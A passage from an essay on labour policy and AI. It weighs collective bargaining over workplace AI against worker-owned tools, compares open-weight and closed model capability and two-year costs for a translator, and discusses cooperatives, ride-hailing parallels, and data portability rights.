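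The best argument against the plan is that it would take too long. Politico's journalists formed their union in 2021, got their first contract in 2024, and needed until May 2026 to get rid of two AI products that violated it. The process took five years even though they succeeded at every stage, and most workers in technology and finance haven't started to organize. A law requiring every employer to give notice of new AI tools would cover all of them on the day it took effect.

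Stronger unions might also use their power on issues other than AI. The BCIT and screenwriters' talks suggest that unions often put pay and health care first when they have to choose. If unions did insist on keeping most of the savings from AI, employers would have less reason to invest in it, and customers would pay more. The non-union majority would share that cost without getting a contract.

The plan also faces political obstacles. Rhinehart (2026), in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, says that Republicans have repeatedly blocked stronger labour laws and that President Trump has destroyed the independence of the National Labor Relations Board. Rhinehart writes from the labour side, as a former AFL-CIO lawyer and a senior fellow at the Economic Policy Institute. However, the House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2026 to help newly formed unions get a first contract, according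 to the Economic Policy Institute's *Collective bargaining and right to organize*.

Supporters of the plan can reply that direct regulation isn't moving quickly either. The Stop Spying Bosses Act and the No Robot Bosses Act, which would restrict workplace surveillance and automated management, were introduced in 2023, and unions were still campaigning for them in July 2026. A single law would also have trouble fitting both a film set and a hospital, while bargaining is good at fitting rules to each workplace.

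Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested to Axios that the rules unions have negotiated could easily become federal policy. That seems right for some of them. Politico's 60 days' notice and IATSE's protection from liability could go into a statute almost word for word. The screenwriters' pay rule would be much harder to copy because it relies on a schedule of minimum fees for each kind of writing, and most workers have no such schedule.

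## Whether workers could own their AI tools

Bargaining rights take years to win, and they apply to tools that somebody else owns. The translator at the pump company could get her own tool much sooner. She could open a private account today, or buy a computer and run an open-weight model on it. With enough colleagues, she could also set up a tool owned by a cooperative, a union or a professional body.

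### What she would hold

| Layer | Private account | Open-weight model on her own computer | Cooperative, union or professional body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor | She keeps a copy, under a licence | The body keeps a copy, or rents from a vendor |
| Hardware | Vendor or cloud company | Worker | The body or a cloud company |
| Account | Worker, on the vendor's terms | None needed | The body, under rules its members set |
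| Configuration | Worker can copy most of the text | Worker | Member or body, depending on the rules |
| Logs | Worker and vendor | Worker | The body |
| Output | Employer | Employer | Employer |

The last row is the same throughout because an employer's claim to what its staff produce doesn't depend on whose tool they used.

A worker can keep a private account when she changes jobs, but the vendor can change the terms. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro plan still costs $200 a month but provides half as much usage as before. For a subscriber who relied on the full allowance, the price per unit of usage has in effect doubled.

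If a translator has a model on her own computer, nobody can withdraw it or change it overnight. But she depends on a company to publish the next model, and she has to do her own IT support. She may also not be able to do everything locally. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) describes software from the chipmaker NVIDIA that runs everyday tasks on the user's machine and sends harder ones to a cloud model. A translator who used it would own the tool that handles her routine pages but would still have to rent one for difficult pages.

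She could also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. If the licence lets several companies host the same model, she can leave one that raises its prices without learning a new tool. The host is then as easy to replace as the skipper in Hart and Moore's example. This gives her much of the security of ownership without having to buy a computer, though the host can see her prompts.

What members own when they share a tool depends on what their organization buys. A translators' association that resold access to a commercial model would own no model or hardware, but it would administer the accounts and hold the logs, which employers normally use to control staff. Each member would have one vote on how the association used them, and so less control than an artisan had over a chisel.

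### How far open-weight models trail

A self-owned tool is only worth having if it is good enough for the job. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, it identified the first date on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of AI progress.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

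Other estimates are less favorable to open models. The research group Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, about the gap in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests. A manual for a new pump is more like a private test because developers haven't seen it either, so the longer figure is probably the better guide for a translator.

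All of these figures describe the best open-weight models, which she could not run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Walker says a desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory can run a model with 120 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth as many. If each parameter takes half a byte, a common level of compression, the smaller model needs 60 gigabytes and Kimi needs 1,500. She would need at least twelve such desktops just to hold Kimi in memory.

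Epoch AI found that models that fit on one high-end gaming graphics card lagged the best AI by 6 to 12 months. It warned that the lag might be longer in real use because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests. The comparison ends in August 2025. If the range still holds, a worker using such a model would have a tool about as capable as the best AI available at some point between December 2025 and June 2026.

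Whether a worker loses anything by using an older model depends on the task. Suppose she needs 10 minutes to check a page drafted by the newest model and 12 minutes to check one drafted by a year-old model. At 20 pages a day, she loses 40 minutes by using the older model. If both drafts need the same corrections, she loses no time. The difference matters most for work that the older model can't do at all, such as running a long project unattended.

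Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, thinks local models are getting fairly close to the leading cloud models on everyday tasks, from coding to managing a calendar. Ackerman also writes for a computer retailer, which has an interest in that being true. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, which is consistent with Ackerman's view.

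However, if the pump company sets its page targets by what the newest model can do, an employed translator with an older model falls behind, even if her tool works as well as it ever did.

### What two years would cost

Suppose the translator works 450 days over two years and sends the AI 100 requests a day. Each request contains 4,000 tokens of instructions, glossary and source text, and each reply is 400 tokens, or about 300 words. In total, the translator sends 180 million tokens and receives 18 million.

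A paid AI plan costs $20 a month, according to Wait's *Is There Any Point In Buying An AI Subscription?* (2026), and Ackerman puts the top of the range at $200. For metered use, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A small NVIDIA desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory costs $6,995, according to Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026).

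The electricity figure is based on assumptions, not a published price. If the desktop draws 200 watts for eight hours each working day, it uses 720 kilowatt-hours, which costs $144 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Arrangement | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| Standard subscription | $480 |
| Metered use of Kimi K3.1 Pro | $540 |
| Metered use of Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,080 |
| Top-tier subscription | $4,800 |
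| Own desktop, including electricity | $7,139 |

Owning the tool costs about 15 times as much as the standard subscription, and the model is weaker. She would need to use about 13 times as much AI before the desktop became cheaper than paying for Kimi by the token. A programmer running agents all day might use that much, but a translator almost certainly would not.

If she sold the desktop for half its price after two years, her cost would fall to about $3,640. In September, before the shortage of memory chips pushed the price up, buyers could still get this machine for close to its launch price of $3,999, according to Funk.

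Ownership is so expensive mainly because the machine would sit idle for most of the day. Novaknown reports that a laptop with the same amount of memory runs OpenAI's largest open model at up to 79 tokens a second. At that speed, the machine would write a day's 40,000 tokens of replies in less than nine minutes, plus some time to read the requests. Ten translators who shared one desktop would pay about $714 each over the two years. AI hardware is easier to share than an artisan's chisel, which favours cooperative over individual ownership.

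Novaknown predicts that computers on people's desks will beat rented AI, much as machines that companies could own beat the shared "computer utility" of the 1960s. But the buyers in that precedent were companies. If local AI gets cheap, the pump company can run it on its own server. It would then depend less on a vendor and have at least as much access to its staff's prompts as before.

### Obstacles inside the workplace

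Ackerman's main argument for local AI, apart from cost, is that the data never leaves the user's machine. This addresses concerns about vendors, but an employer may still object to the worker holding the data. When the translator copies a customer's accident report to her own desktop, the company can't delete it or check her machine for viruses. One answer is to run the open-weight model of her choice, with her instructions, on the company's server. The documents then stay within the company and she keeps her method, but the company gets the logs.

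Her tool also needs access to documents, and the employer decides which ones it may open. Without access to the document store, for example, it can't check how an earlier manual described the same valve. Unless workers have a right of access like the one Zhang and Xu propose for certified AI agents, a worker could own her tool and still have no material to use it on.

Liability is an easier problem than it looks. Suppose her assistant turns a limit of 16 bar into 160, she misses the error and a pump bursts. The company would normally have to compensate anyone hurt by an employee's careless work, whoever owned the software, so it has a fair reason to want a say in which tools she uses. Neither of them could expect much from the tool's supplier, since OpenAI caps what it owes an individual subscriber and open-weight licences usually disclaim liability. A model on her own computer doesn't change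 unless she changes it, so investigators could run the same page through it again. That may be impossible with a hosted model that the vendor has since updated. A freelancer would have to bear the risk herself, though a professional body could arrange group insurance.

The objection on cost is more serious, because workers who own their tools have to pay for them, while an employer that expects AI-assisted output avoids the expense. Huxiu's columnist compares a subscription that staff buy for themselves to a ticket for a race that their employer makes them run. An equipment allowance would move the cost back to the employer. Some employers could afford one, since the desktop works out at $297 a month, almost exactly the median AI spending that Microsoft employees reported in their voluntary spreadsheet. But an employer that pays an allowance can attach conditions to it, and might end up with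 most of the control it would have had over its own tool.

### Drivers who own the car

Ride-hailing is the most familiar case of people who own expensive equipment but have little control. An Uber driver typically supplies the car, fuel and insurance, while Uber's software offers the trips and sets the fares. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were workers, entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday, even though they brought their own cars. The court noted that Uber penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, could remove those with poor ratings, and owned the technology it used to control them.

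Schwartz, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, describes similar arrangements in other trades. Delivery apps track couriers' speed, accuracy and whether they keep to a script, and sometimes calculate their pay from the results. A call centre in Colombia put cameras in the homes of remote staff and used an AI system to scan the video for rule violations. Some of the centre's clients had asked for the monitoring, although they didn't employ the staff and neither they nor the centre had any claim to the rooms where the staff worked.

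A translator with her own AI could end up in the same position. If her jobs come through a platform that sets the price per page and ranks her by speed, the platform controls her income and pace whatever software she uses. Merchants had similar control over weavers who owned their looms but not the yarn.

A ride-hailing driver owns the car but not the software that determines where it goes and what the ride costs. An AI assistant is closer to that software because it shapes how the work is done, so owning one should give a worker more say over her methods than owning a car gives a driver. It would not give her any say over price, deadlines or who gets the next job, for which she would need other customers or collective bargaining.

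### Tools that a group already owns

Drivers have also tried to own the software. The Drivers Cooperative launched a ride-hailing app in New York in 2021, and thousands of drivers signed up. Uber and Lyft still dominate the city, largely because passengers open the app that already has the most cars. A cooperative can write or buy good software and still lack customers, and a driver who owns only a car has much the same problem.

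READ-COOP in Austria is an AI cooperative that has lasted. It runs Transkribus, a tool for transcribing old handwriting, which grew out of an EU research project. The cooperative was founded in 2019, now has more than 200 members and supports itself by charging users per page processed. Cooperative ownership suits this task because big AI companies had little interest in documents such as eighteenth-century parish registers, and the users had the transcripts needed to train the models. But many of the members are employers, such as archives and universities. An archivist whose employer belongs to READ-COOP doesn't own her tool in any sense that would help her in a dispute with that employer.

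Other groups want to own the data rather than the model. Gray (2025), in *The Future of Workers and AI*, describes organisations of community health workers in California that are planning data trusts, which would hold records of their care work under local control. Clients could withdraw consent and audit what happened to their data. Gray, an anthropologist at Microsoft Research whose team is helping with the designs, gives no figures on size and reports no results, so it is too early to count this as a success. Small organisations could afford a data trust, though, because the storage, rules and trusted people it needs cost far less than training a model.

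Union ownership might work best for this kind of tool. A translators' union could keep a shared glossary of general engineering terms and a set of tested instructions, and let members use them with whatever model was best that month. The glossary would go out of date more slowly than the model, and members could improve it themselves. The union would have to keep customers' confidential material out, and members who compete for work might hold back their best entries.

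### Letting workers take their configuration with them

Portability would give workers less than ownership. The employer would keep the account, and the worker would have the right to export her general instructions and preferences in a form another assistant can read. Crimmins's proposal to divide the configuration between employer and professional is one example.

The numerical example from property-rights theory shows why this could be enough. When the employer owned the tool, the worker expected only 15, half of the 30 she would add, and mastering the tool would cost her 20. Now suppose she can export her set-up, and it would be worth 12 to her in another job. She is sure of the 12, so the two sides bargain only over the other 18. She gets 12 plus half of 18, or 21, which is more than the 20 it costs her to master the tool. The employer still owns the tool and still spends 40 on connecting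 it to company systems. The total gain rises from 20 to 30, the same as if each side had its own licence. Any export value above 10 would also make mastering the tool worthwhile for her.

European law contains a weak version of this right. Article 20 of the EU's data protection regulation lets people obtain personal data that they have provided, in a machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. It applies only where the data processing rests on consent or a contract, and employers often rely on other legal grounds. Regulators' guidance also excludes data that a company has inferred about someone. So a translator might be able to claim preferences she typed in, but probably not the profile that her AI assistant built from her corrections. Article 20 also wouldn't cover most of her glossary, because it isn't personal data.

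Schwartz points out that AI systems collect detailed records of how well each person works, but workers often can't see them, so they can't show a new employer what they have achieved. A right to export those records would help the best performers most. It could also backfire, because once some applicants can share their records, employers may start to ask everyone for them.

A portability law would also have to separate a worker's craft from her employer's secrets. The simplest approach is to store them in separate files from the start, one for general style and one for customer information, and to give her a right to take only the first.

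### Public models, or bargaining over the employer's tools

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for publicly funded AI models as an alternative to those of private companies. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released such a model, Apertus, with open weights and in two sizes. The larger has 70 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. If governments kept a public model up to date, workers would no longer depend on a company's willingness to publish its weights. This would not affect the other layers, though, and an employer could impose a public model on its staff as easily as a private one.

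Other proposals leave the tools with employers and give workers more power over how employers use them. Schwartz would make companies legally responsible for workers they direct through software, let unions bargain with the firm at the top of a chain of contractors, and require employers to tell staff what data they collect. Employers would also have to strip names from the data, so that an AI system could flag a dangerous warehouse aisle but not the slowest worker. Gray wants workers to control and bargain over workplace data, calling it "the most valuable bargaining chip workers could grab hold of".

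For employees, this approach has advantages over owning the tools. The employer pays for the best model available, keeps confidential files on its own systems and takes responsibility for mistakes. Bargaining can also cover matters that owning a tool would not affect, such as page targets and cameras. The machinists at Kongsberg edited their own programs even though they did not own their tools. Private tools can also weaken collective rights, as the private ChatGPT accounts did in the Hamburg case.

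The approach depends on workers having someone to bargain for them, and most American workers don't. It also does little for freelancers. In the United States, independent translators who agreed on a minimum price per page could be breaking competition law, because the exemption that lets employees bargain together generally doesn't cover independent businesses. Freelancers already buy their own equipment and often choose their own methods, so they would give up little by using a private account or a shared tool. They could realistically form a cooperative that owned a good glossary and rented a model, which would cost each member less than a new laptop.
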